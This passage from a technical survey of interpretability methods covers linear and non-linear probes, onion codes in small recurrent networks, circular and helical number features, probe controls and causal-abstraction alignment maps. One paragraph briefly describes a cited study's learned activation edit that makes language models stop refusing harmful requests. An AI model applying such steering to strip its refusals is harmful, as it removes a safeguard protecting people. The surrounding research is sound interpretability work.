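The layer appears to hold another copy of "food". A linear probe could use that copy to cancel the 1.5f and read the product fk, which is +1 when the text mentions both a food and a country, or neither. So in this picture one could relabel "country" just as one relabels colour. But relabelling would not remove the network's non-linear computation, because the network has to output "country" itself, and its next layer computes it from distance. Othello-GPT never has to output a disc's colour, because the legal moves depend only on which discs belong to the player to move. Relabelling the board therefore removes a multiplication that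 only the researcher needed.

### Removing the directions and retraining the probe

A linear probe that decodes the board almost perfectly might use only one of several representations of it. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, checked for others by erasing the one they had found. They trained a linear probe for each square after layer 5, using 50,000 games and the relative labels, and its accuracy on 10,000 test games was 99.4%. A three-class probe depends only on the differences between class scores, so two directions describe it, such as "mine" minus "yours" and "mine" minus "empty". They set the activations' components in the plane of these two directions to zero and trained a new probe on the same games, which had an accuracy of 33%. They concluded that the network's representation of the board is unique.

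This is a linear erasure test with one round of removal. A later section covers methods that repeat the removal. The result could have come out differently, because a new probe can sometimes recover a concept after the old probe's direction has been removed, as the "cat" and "happy" example showed.

The 33% is hard to interpret, though. Singh and colleagues call it random performance, which is right for three equally common classes, but about half of all squares are empty, so a probe that always answered "empty" should score around 50%. Pranjal Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that a linear model given only the move number and the position of the square is right 56% of the time. Removing two of 512 dimensions seems unlikely to destroy that much information. The 33% may be an average over the three classes, which would support the conclusion. It is also possible that the retrained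 probe failed to learn properly and so could have missed a second copy. Nanda and colleagues' linear probes had similarly low accuracies of 34% to 37% on a random network, although Li and colleagues' linear probes scored above 70% on a random network.

Singh and colleagues also retrained only a linear probe, so they didn't test for non-linear copies. A two-layer probe for colour would be a useful way to look for them. If colour is available only as ownership times turn, this probe should also fail once ownership is erased. If it succeeded, the network would have a non-linear code for the board that the relative labels don't explain.

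### Floors and ceilings for probe scores

A probe can also score well because the label is easy to guess from the input, without the network having computed much. In Othello, a simple record of who placed a disc on each square gives away a good deal of the board. It shows exactly which squares are empty, and it gives the right owner for every disc whose colour is still the one it started with. To measure what the network adds, Garg compares each probe with a *floor*, the score achievable from a stated set of simple input features, and a *ceiling*, the score achievable from the full input. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the probe's share of it is

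(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, the ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. Garg built the floor from features that don't require simulating flips: the move number, the square's position, and whether anyone played there and, if so, who and when. The headroom above this floor comes from the part of the board that depends on flips.

In one version of the comparison every model is linear, and the activations come from layer 5 for the absolute board and layer 6 for the relative one. Garg trained one probe on the move features, one on the activations, and one on both together:

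| Input to the linear probe | Black/white/empty | Mine/theirs/empty |
|---|---|---|
| Move features | 0.768 | 0.808 |
| Activations | 0.745 | 0.986 |
| Both | 0.767 | 0.989 |
| Gain from adding activations | −0.001 | 0.180 |

Adding the activations did nothing for the absolute board, but recovered nearly all the headroom for the relative one. Garg concludes that disc placement accounts for the linear probe's accuracy on the absolute board, but most of that accuracy seems to come simply from knowing which squares are empty. About 46% of squares are empty in Garg's data, and the move features identify all of them. An overall accuracy of 0.768 then implies only about 57% on the occupied squares, not much better than chance. The linear model on the move features has the same difficulty as the linear probe on the activations, since neither can multiply ownership by turn. So the −0.001 means that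 a linear probe can't use the network's information about flips when the labels are black and white, not that the network fails to track them.

Garg's non-linear probe for the absolute board had an accuracy of 0.89, against a non-linear floor of 0.80, so it recovered only 45% of the headroom. The activations probably contain more information about the absolute board than this. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than Li and colleagues, whose best probe had an accuracy of 0.983. With the same floor, their probe would recover about nine tenths of the headroom, close to the 92% that Garg reports for the linear probe on the relative board. The datasets differ, so this comparison is rough.

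The result depends on the choice of floor. With only the move number and the square's position as features, the non-linear floor for the absolute board drops to 0.62, and even the linear probe appears to recover a third of the headroom. A floor that approximated flips would be higher than 0.80 and leave less accuracy to attribute to the network. Probing a random network is a related control, but it subtracts only the information that random layers happen to preserve, whereas a floor lets the researcher choose which shortcut to rule out.

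When the input doesn't fully determine the label, a probe's score should be compared with its ceiling, the highest score the input allows. Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several studies, and probed them for the total weight that the studies should get. On a noisier set of studies, the share of variance that the probe explained fell from 0.64 to 0.40 because the data contained less information about the answer, not because the representation was worse. The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the probe's share of the headroom rose from 78% to 82%.

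Garg also computed floors for published probes of language models, using only short sequences of words or letters from the text. For probes that predict a user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status from a conversation, the floors were 92% to 98%, and the best published probes scored 94% to 98%. Those scores neither show nor rule out that the model represents the user. Probes for whether a statement is true exceeded the floor by much more. After training on comparisons of numbers, they were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where the floor was 49%.

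## Non-linear codes that networks learn unprompted

BlueDot trained its puzzle network to have an unusual representation, and Othello-GPT's apparently non-linear code turned out to be linear when probed with better labels. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) provides stronger evidence that ordinary training can produce a non-linear code. Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained small networks to memorise and repeat short sequences. The smallest networks stored all the tokens along the same directions and kept them in order by giving each position a different magnitude.

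### A sequence stored by magnitude

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and stores what it retains from them in a single vector of activations, the hidden state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units (GRUs), whose gates control how much each new token overwrites the state. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, followed by a start signal, and then had to output the same tokens in order, with each output fed back as the next input. Networks with 48 units repeated 95% of the test sequences without error, those with 64 units 97%, and larger ones nearly all.

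When the input ends, the hidden state has to contain the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues built a toy model to show how magnitudes can do this. It adds a fixed vector for each token to the state, the first at full size, the next multiplied by 0.4, the next by 0.4² = 0.16, and so on. In the simplest case there is one unit and two possible tokens, A = +1 and B = −1. Three tokens then give

h = x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.16x₃

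For the sequence ABB, h is 0.44. The later tokens' contributions always add up to less than 1, so the positive sign shows that the first token is A. Subtracting its contribution leaves −0.56, so the second token is B. Subtracting that token's contribution leaves −0.16, so the third is also B. Csordás and colleagues call this an *onion representation* because the network must peel off one layer before it can read the next. It uses its own last output to determine which layer to remove.

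A linear probe can still recover some information from such a code. In the one-unit example, the best threshold on h identifies the first token 100% of the time, the second 75% and the third 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy falls for later tokens because earlier tokens have a larger effect on h.

### Testing the linear explanations first

Csordás and colleagues had expected a linear code in which each position has its own subspace (its own set of directions). To test this, they ran a network on two sequences and copied part of the final state for one into the final state for the other. If that part holds the second token, for example, the network should output the other sequence with only its second token changed. They used a version of distributed alignment search to learn which directions to copy for each position.

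This failed for most network sizes, so the next test used subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A network that stores pairs can look up the token it has just produced and output the one that follows. The smallest networks failed this test as well.

The third hypothesis came from looking at the gates. In a network with 1,024 units, individual gates closed sharply at different positions. In one with 64 units, all the gates closed gradually and together, which would store each token at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues therefore tried to replace the token at position j by adding a rescaled difference between two token vectors:

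h′ = h + sⱼ ⊙ (e_new − e_old), where sⱼ = gγʲ + βj + b

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit. The token vectors e and the scaling parameters g, γ, β and b are learned while the network stays frozen. The table gives the accuracy of all three edits and of probes trained to read the sequence from the final state.

| Hidden units | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
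| Edit: one subspace per token | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Edit: one subspace per pair | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Edit: onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Linear probe | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Small neural network probe | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion probe | 0.92 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In networks with 48 or 64 units, only the onion edit works. When Csordás and colleagues fixed γ and β at 1, so that the scale could not shrink with position, the edit's accuracy fell to 21%. Linear codes emerge gradually as networks get larger. Networks with 256 units store pairs in linear subspaces, and only those with 512 or more have a clean subspace for each token.

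The onion edit also works on the largest networks, so its success alone is weak evidence of an onion code. Csordás and colleagues suspect that the edit can imitate the largest networks' codes because the gates in those networks also close in order of position. The case for onion codes in the small networks therefore depends on the linear edits failing where the onion edit succeeds. That failure doesn't seem to come from a weak search method, because the linear edit for pairs had an accuracy of 0.95 on 64-unit networks trained without receiving their own outputs, which makes peeling impossible.

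The proposed explanation for the onion, a shortage of space, can't fully account for why 64-unit networks learn one when feedback allows it. Csordás and colleagues point out that a linear code has to distinguish about 300 combinations of token and position, while an onion needs only 30 directions. But the 64-unit control networks, which had no feedback, solved the task perfectly, and a linear probe read 89% of their sequences, so 64 units have enough room for a linear code.

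### What the onion hides, and from whom

On the 64-unit onion, a small neural network reached only 4%, compared with 1% for a linear probe and 97% for the onion probe. The onion probe succeeded because it has the right procedure built in. It identifies the largest token, subtracts that token's scaled vector and repeats. In an erasure test, a standard non-linear attacker could therefore fail on a representation that contains almost the entire sequence.

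The low scores overstate how hard it is to read individual tokens from the onion code with a linear probe. A sequence seems to count as correct only if every token is correct, since guessing would get 3% of single tokens right. A linear probe may well be able to read the first token or two.

The hidden state is roughly a sum of fixed vectors, each determined by a token and its position, so in Garg and colleagues' terms the onion is stored linearly. It cannot be read linearly, however, because the vectors for one token at different positions point in nearly the same direction and differ mainly in length.

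Onion representations suit tasks that read items back in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not look for them in transformers, but they suspect that large language models could learn something similar, because these models also have to fit many concepts into relatively few dimensions.

### Circles and helices

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features in language models that take up more than one dimension. They used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each representation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions and plotted the activations that each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and the months of the year each lay in order around a circle.

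Representing a circle takes two dimensions, but so does representing any two unrelated concepts. To distinguish these cases, Engels and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature *irreducible* only if rotating and shifting it cannot split it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible if they vary independently. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other.

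Linear probes can nevertheless read a circle. Number the days 0 to 6 and put day k at the angle θₖ = 2πk/7, with coordinates x = cos θₖ and y = sin θₖ. Each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. A linear probe for one particular day m can use

x·cos θₘ + y·sin θₘ = cos(θₖ − θₘ)

This is 1 for day m and at most 0.62 for any other, so a threshold separates them perfectly. No straight line in the plane separates some groupings of days, such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other four. But the identity of the day is linearly decodable, because decoding it requires two directions rather than a curved function. Engels and colleagues agree, and say their circles are "non-linear" only in the sense that the subspace has more than one dimension.

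The same applies to numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix. A simple helix represents a number a with the coordinates a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), where T is the length of one turn. Each coordinate can again be read by its own linear probe. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add numbers with a "Clock" algorithm, which combines the helices of the two inputs into the helix of the answer. Adding two angles requires products of their coordinates, since cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A network can thus do non-linear arithmetic on values it stores in a linearly readable form.

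Whether models use the whole circle is less certain. Engels and colleagues report intervention experiments on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B as evidence that the models use these circles to add days and months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds instead that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) question whether the stretches between the days mean anything. They moved the representation of a weekday around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B and measured how later layers responded. The response changed slowly near each of the seven days and quickly in between, so the circle behaved more like seven separate states.

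Engels and colleagues had suggested that a representation's position between two days encodes the time of day. Gupta and colleagues found that naming an hour shifted a day's representation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size, and moving a representation halfway to the next day hardly changed the hour the model predicted. If Gupta and colleagues are right, the weekday code is closer to seven labels than to a continuous curve, and is even less of a challenge to linear probes.

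### Which form of the linear representation hypothesis fails

The weekday circle refutes the claim that every concept has a single direction, but not a broader version of the strong form, in which a concept may occupy a subspace of several directions. The onion refutes that broader version for small GRUs, at least if a subspace must allow one position's token to be read and edited separately from the others. The onion could still fit a version that requires only linear storage. Neither result contradicts the weak form, since many other concepts do have directions.

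Lee and colleagues list both circles and onions as counterexamples to the strong form. But under the definition they propose, a concept is linear if some matrix W and offset b make the loss of Wh + b small enough. Wh + b may have several outputs, so a seven-way linear classifier of weekdays meets this definition. The onion in the 64-unit GRUs does not meet it for the whole sequence, since linear probes recovered only 1% of sequences.

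### The missing example in pretrained language models

The GRU result concerns a small network trained on one artificial task. In August 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard wrote in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that no pretrained large language model was known to store a causal variable non-linearly. A causal variable is an intermediate quantity in an algorithm that the network carries out, so changing it inside the network changes the output as the algorithm predicts. Geiger had co-written the GRU study and so was not inclined to overlook such cases.

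*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) refers to "growing evidence" of non-linear encoding and cites six papers, all from 2025 or earlier. Two are the GRU study, which isn't about pretrained models, and the helix study, whose coordinates are linear. A third, a benchmark for interpretability methods, contains a more promising candidate for a non-linear code. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, so it presumably tracks whether the ones digits sum to more than 9. But distributed alignment search, which rotates the activations and swaps some of the resulting coordinates, did not find this "carry" variable.

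Sutter and colleagues got the edit to work by allowing a slightly more flexible linear map on two of the rotated coordinates, but then showed that this success was spurious. In the plane of those two coordinates, one direction separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and another shifted the model's answer by 10. The learned map connected these directions, but the model itself apparently does not. Deleting the whole plane lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about the same as deleting a random plane.

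So this model has no convincing linear representation of the carry, but that doesn't mean it represents the carry non-linearly. It may add numbers without computing a carry at all, as an algorithm based on helices might allow. Searching for the carry with unrestricted non-linear maps would not settle whether the model computes one, because such maps can make any network appear to implement any algorithm.

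Two other papers from 2026 address the question more directly but don't answer it. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* describes a learned edit that makes models stop refusing harmful requests. When the edit was restricted to a linear map and retrained, its effect dropped sharply on both models tested. This shows that a non-linear edit steers refusal better. But the edit was trained to move activations along fixed linear directions at a set of sites in the network, so the method relies on refusal being linear at those sites.

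*Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) reports that the effects of instruction representations at different layers don't combine linearly, and that the representations of eight tasks form clusters that straight lines cannot separate in a two-dimensional plot. The first result concerns how the network computes rather than how it stores information. The second is weak evidence of non-linear storage because the plotting method, linear discriminant analysis, can use up to seven dimensions to separate eight groups, and clusters that overlap in two dimensions may be separable in all seven. None of this work provides a clear example of the kind that Geiger and colleagues said was missing.

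### How often non-linear probes do better

*POOLBENCH* (Agarwal, 2026) compared linear probes with small neural networks on 17 concepts, such as academic tone and hedging, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each probe's input was the average of a passage's activations. Agarwal flagged a concept as non-linear if the neural network's AUC was at least 0.03 higher than the linear probe's. Six concepts met this threshold on Llama, the same six on Gemma and five of them on Mistral, for a total of 17 of the 51 combinations of concept and model.

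The true share may be lower. Agarwal also reports that on five difficult concepts, such as causation and contrast, both probes were close to chance and the neural network scored 0.008 to 0.18 below the linear probe. Two of the five, legal formality and negation density, are also listed as concepts where the neural network supposedly did better by 0.03. Without those two, 11 of 51 combinations remain, covering frustration, film-review sentiment, toxicity and deference. Linear probes already do fairly well on these four, with average AUCs between 0.70 and 0.90. Non-linear probes therefore help mostly on concepts where linear probes partly succeed, and small neural networks mostly fail when linear probes do.

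Agarwal concludes that the models represent the difficult concepts poorly in any form. That is plausible, but the neural network probes could have missed a non-linear code. Each concept had only 1,400 training passages, and Agarwal attributes these probes' lower scores to overfitting.

Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, found no gap between linear and non-linear probes for spatial relations in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Both identified relations such as "above" and "left" almost perfectly. But the sentences stated the relation outright, as in "The cup is above the table", so a probe only had to detect which phrase had occurred. In Pranjal Garg's terms, the floor was so high that a non-linear probe had hardly any headroom to improve on a linear one.

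Relations between words pose a different problem, since the label belongs to a pair of representations. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, call a relation linear if there are matrices L and R such that

L·a + R·b = 0

exactly when the words with vectors a and b are related. They measured how far 40 relations deviate from this in GloVe and two language models, RoBERTa and ModernBERT. The average error was 0 for inflection and derivation, which link different forms of a word, and 0.45 to 0.47 for encyclopedic relations such as country and language. It was 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic relations such as part and whole.

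We can learn less about the models from these errors than it seems, because the errors were computed on the same word pairs used to fit the matrices. Most of the inflectional and derivational relations had 100 to 200 pairs, while each word vector had at least 300 dimensions. With fewer pairs than dimensions, one can find suitable matrices for one-to-one pairs of almost any vectors, including random ones.

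For many-to-many relations, the definition itself produces errors. Suppose the data link India to both Hindi and English, and Britain to English. The two Indian pairs require R·Hindi = R·English. The equation for Britain and English then implies L·Britain + R·Hindi = 0, which incorrectly links Britain to Hindi. No set of word vectors can avoid this, so a high error can come from the relation rather than from a non-linear code in the model.

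## Probes that succeed on random labels and random networks

A probe can score well because its labels are easy to guess from the input, as Garg's floors for Othello showed. A large enough probe can also memorise random labels, and even a linear probe can do well on the representations of a network with random weights. In all three cases, the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the network learned the concept in training.

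### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can memorise. They worked with ELMo, a language model from 2018 that computes a vector for each word from its context, and with the task of labelling each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every distinct word a random tag, drawn with the same frequencies as the real tags. If "dog" happens to draw "adverb", every occurrence of "dog" counts as an adverb. A probe can only get these labels right by identifying the word and remembering its tag, and on words that were not in its training data it can only guess. They define a probe's *selectivity* as

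selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The table gives accuracies in percent on ELMo's first contextual layer. The last three probes squeeze the representation through only ten dimensions.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
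| Linear, ten dimensions | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, ten units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, ten units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

The large non-linear probes gained 0.1 points over the linear probe on real tags and more than 21 points on random tags, so their small advantage on real tags could easily come from the probe itself. The linear probe also memorised a lot, because it has about 46,000 weights and a few hundred common words make up much of any English text.

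Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, was the most popular way to limit a probe at the time, but it slightly lowered the selectivity of both large non-linear probes. Using fewer hidden units, training on less data and penalizing large weights each raised selectivity, but only at some settings.

Hewitt and Liang also compared the errors of linear and non-linear probes. The non-linear probes often labelled the "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, though it is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that these probes found separate signs of a plural and of a name in the representation and combined them. If so, the probes were computing a category that ELMo had not computed itself.

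But restricting the probe can also hide information. After tuning for selectivity, a probe with two hidden layers identified each word's parent in the sentence's grammatical tree with 92.8% accuracy. A bilinear probe, which multiplies pairs of word vectors but has no hidden layer, reached 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang conclude that ELMo stores some syntactic information in a form that the simpler probe can't use.

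Selectivity can change which layer looks better. A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first contextual layer, 96.6% on its second and 96.3% on an untrained network that received ELMo's context-free word embeddings. The second layer was only 0.3 points more accurate than the untrained network, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6. Subtracting selectivity from accuracy gives the share of random tags the probe memorised, which was 75.7% on the untrained network and 65.2% on the second layer. Word identity is harder to read from the second layer, so the probe there must get more of its accuracy from something else.

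Control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes this objection and reports that accuracy on the control task dropped substantially for all three probing methods when a random model replaced the pretrained one. A layer can thus have high selectivity because it has discarded word identity, even if it encodes parts of speech no better than another layer.

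Pimentel and colleagues object that the control task is too easy. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in the control task, so the best model there is a lookup table that guesses the most common tag for new words. The highest possible accuracy therefore differs between the real task and the control task, and the gap between a probe's two accuracies reflects both this difference and the probe's capacity to memorise. Researchers still use the method. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025), for example, uses it to guard against probes that simply learn that "walk" is a verb.

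### The cost of reaching an accuracy

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the effort needed for a probe to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the representations and their labels, Bob has only the representations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If Alice and Bob share a model that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. The total is the model's log loss summed over all the labels. But Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

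Their *online code* covers this cost without sending any weights:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its training procedure and its random seed.
2. Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a model, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
3. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
4. Alice uses the probe's probabilities to encode the next block of labels, which is about as large as everything sent before it.
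5. They repeat steps 3 and 4 until Bob has every label.

If t₁, t₂, … , t_S are the numbers of labels sent after each block, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first tᵢ labels, the length of the message is

L = t₁·log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their representations)

Suppose there are 1,600 yes/no labels. The probe learns one set from a few examples and has to memorise the other. With invented losses, the message builds up like this:

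| Labels | Bits per label, easy rule | Cost | Bits per label, memorised | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 101–200 | 0.2 | 20 | 0.9 | 90 |
| 201–400 | 0.1 | 20 | 0.7 | 140 |
| 401–800 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.4 | 160 |
| 801–1,600 | 0.025 | 20 | 0.1 | 80 |
| Total | | 180 | | 570 |

Both probes end up predicting well, so their final accuracies might be similar, but the second message is three times as long because that probe needed far more examples. Usable information, defined earlier, depends only on the lowest loss that a predictor in the family can reach, while description length also depends on how hard that predictor is to find.

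Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe of two hidden layers. Sending the 950,028 training labels without a model would take about 5.2 million bits. The table gives the results for real tags first and random tags second:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%), real / random | Online code (kilobits), real / random |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 / 96.3 | 173 / 302 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 / 91.9 | 96 / 515 |
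| Second contextual layer | 97.3 / 89.4 | 115 / 717 |

On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was much longer. The difference in accuracy is probably due to the difference in ceilings again, since the embedding of "love" is the same whether the word is a noun or a verb. Across ten probe sizes, accuracy on the embeddings was higher for the random tags in eight cases, but the code was always shorter for the real tags. Description length was also more stable than accuracy across random seeds. The first contextual layer had the higher accuracy with one seed and the second layer with another, but the first always had the shorter code.

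A second method, the *variational code*, explicitly counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights. It treats each weight as a probability distribution, so that weights whose exact values don't matter take few bits, and it removes units the probe doesn't need. For probes on the first contextual layer, it cut the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. This method finds a suitable probe size during training, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for one by hand.

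Description length also separates trained from random networks more clearly than accuracy does. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's embeddings but replaced the layers above them with random matrices. On part-of-speech tags, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code grew from 192 to 294 kilobits. The code took 462 kilobits with the embeddings alone, so the random layers shortened it by 62% as much as the trained layers did, presumably because even random weights mix in some of a word's context.

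Voita and Titov say that their two codes agree. Both are shorter for trained networks than for random ones, but they can differ a lot in how much shorter. For phrase types such as "noun phrase", the random network's saving was 12% of the trained network's under the online code and 53% under the variational code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites earlier work in which variational codes were often far from the shortest possible and online codes were much closer. For the random network on phrase types, however, the variational code was shorter than the online code, at 877 kilobits compared with 1,081. The ranking of two representations therefore seems more trustworthy than the size of the gap between them.

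### Random networks that linear probes can read

A linear probe is a simple function of the representation, but it can be a complicated function of the input because the network between them is non-linear. This is true even when the network is untrained. For example, no logistic regression can decode the hidden bit from the XOR code described earlier. But if we pass the code's four points through a layer of a hundred random ReLU units, the four resulting activation vectors are almost certain to be linearly independent. A weighted sum of the units can then match any values we choose for the four points, including the values of the hidden bit.

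*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) generalizes this argument using the classical theory of random features. It considers variables in the class of functions that can be built from a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. For common kernels, this class contains many smooth functions. The paper then uses random features whose products approximate the kernel more closely as their number grows. The proposition states that, given enough of these features, a linear probe can predict the variables with arbitrarily small mean squared error, with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

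The number of features needed depends on the variable and may far exceed the width of a real network. For example, even two-layer probes did poorly on the copy of Othello-GPT with random weights. The proposition means that a good fit alone can't distinguish a learned code from a sufficiently rich random one, though it doesn't make every linear probe worthless.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast such a random code with what they call a *linear world model*. In a linear world model, the representation is a linear function of the chosen variables plus a remainder that is small by comparison:

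f(x) = W·z(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here z(x) holds the variables for input x, and ε(x) is everything else, uncorrelated with them. This is a much stronger condition than linear decodability, because the variables must account for most of the variation in the representation. Three diagnostics test for it:

- *Reverse predictivity* runs the regression backwards, from the variables to the representation, and measures the share of the representation's variance they explain. With r independent variables, this can't exceed the share of variance in the r directions along which the data spread most, so Kutluozen and colleagues compare the result with that ceiling.
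- *Spectral concentration* takes those r directions, rescales them to equal variance, and measures how much of each is a linear function of the variables.
- *Transfer* trains a probe under one condition and tests it under another, such as a different drawing style.

They tried the diagnostics on networks that receive two variables in disguise. A fixed set of 256 random cosine waves first scrambles a point in a square, and a two-layer network then computes its features from the result. Some of the networks kept their random weights. Others learned to output the point's coordinates through a linear readout, with or without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. With 1,024 features, the shares of variance explained were:

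| Network | Forward fit (features to variables) | Reverse fit (variables to features) |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | about 1 | about 0.2 |
| Trained without weight decay | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Trained with weight decay | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The random network's forward fit was already close to 1 with about 100 features. A plot of its features shows the square bent into a saddle, whereas the square is a flat plane in the network trained with weight decay. Kutluozen and colleagues attribute this difference to weight decay, because reading a variable from a direction with little variance takes large weights, and penalising those weights pushes the variables into the directions with the most variance. Transfer separated the random network from the trained ones less well, since the random network caught up at large widths.

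Pretrained vision models fall between these extremes, and pretraining clearly adds something that random features lack. Kutluozen and colleagues rendered 10,000 scenes in each of two cartoon styles and probed DINOv3, an image model trained without labels, for the positions of people and animals. Its forward fit was 0.88, compared with 0.33 for the same architecture with random weights. The random model's fit was 0.66 when they tuned the probe's penalty for each model. The reverse fit was 0.18 for the pretrained model and 0.02 for the random one. They compared the reverse fit with its ceiling in one of the two styles, where the pretrained model reached 35% of the possible share and the random one 5%. When they tested the probe on the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one.

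The results were similar on photographs of faces, where pretrained models reached 28% to 36% of the ceiling and random ones 7% to 11%. DINOv3 and CLIP (a model trained on images with captions) decoded the variables better than random networks on two other sets of computer-controlled images, but had a lower reverse fit. The random networks there varied along only a few directions, which raises their reverse fit. From the smallest to the largest of three DINOv3 models, the forward fit on the cartoon scenes rose from 0.855 to 0.914, while the reverse fit fell from 0.257 to 0.169.

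Kutluozen and colleagues say that low scores rule out a linear world model of the chosen variables but not other kinds of structure. They also say that high scores don't prove that such a model exists. The scores depend on which variables the researcher chooses and how they are encoded as numbers. A variable stored faithfully along a curve scores low, and a variable stored along a direction with little variance can also score low.

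This last limit matters for the linear representation hypothesis, which doesn't require a concept to dominate the representation. Suppose a layer stores 100 independent concepts along perpendicular directions, and one has half the amplitude of the others. That concept has a quarter of their variance, so its reverse fit is only a quarter of the ceiling. But the layer still stores it exactly as a direction, and a linear probe can recover it perfectly. Reverse predictivity is therefore useful for testing whether a set of variables organises a representation, but it seems the wrong test of whether a single concept has a direction. A comparison with a random network and a transfer test are more relevant to that question.

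### Interventions with too flexible a map

Interventions are meant to establish whether a network uses a concept, which probes can't do. But a researcher has to find the concept in the representation before editing it, so interventions also face the problem of how flexible the search should be.

The standard test comes from a framework called causal abstraction. As in the distributed alignment search of earlier sections, the researcher copies part of the representation from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. To select that part, the researcher uses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between runs and converts the result back. Distributed alignment search usually restricts the map to a rotation.

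Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens without this restriction. They proved that some alignment map makes any algorithm for a task match any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts can.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- At every layer, some choice of activations leads to each possible output.
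- The network has enough layers and units to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The network matches the algorithm on every swap of values that real inputs can produce. This is possible because the activations identify the input, so an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. For each swap, it can supply activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

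Sutter and colleagues also tested networks that don't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the two names recur. Using flexible non-linear maps, they found near-perfect matches between this algorithm and untrained language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models don't learn the task even when fully trained. With a linear map, the match in the largest model became nearly perfect only after training, and it improved at roughly the same rate as the model's accuracy.

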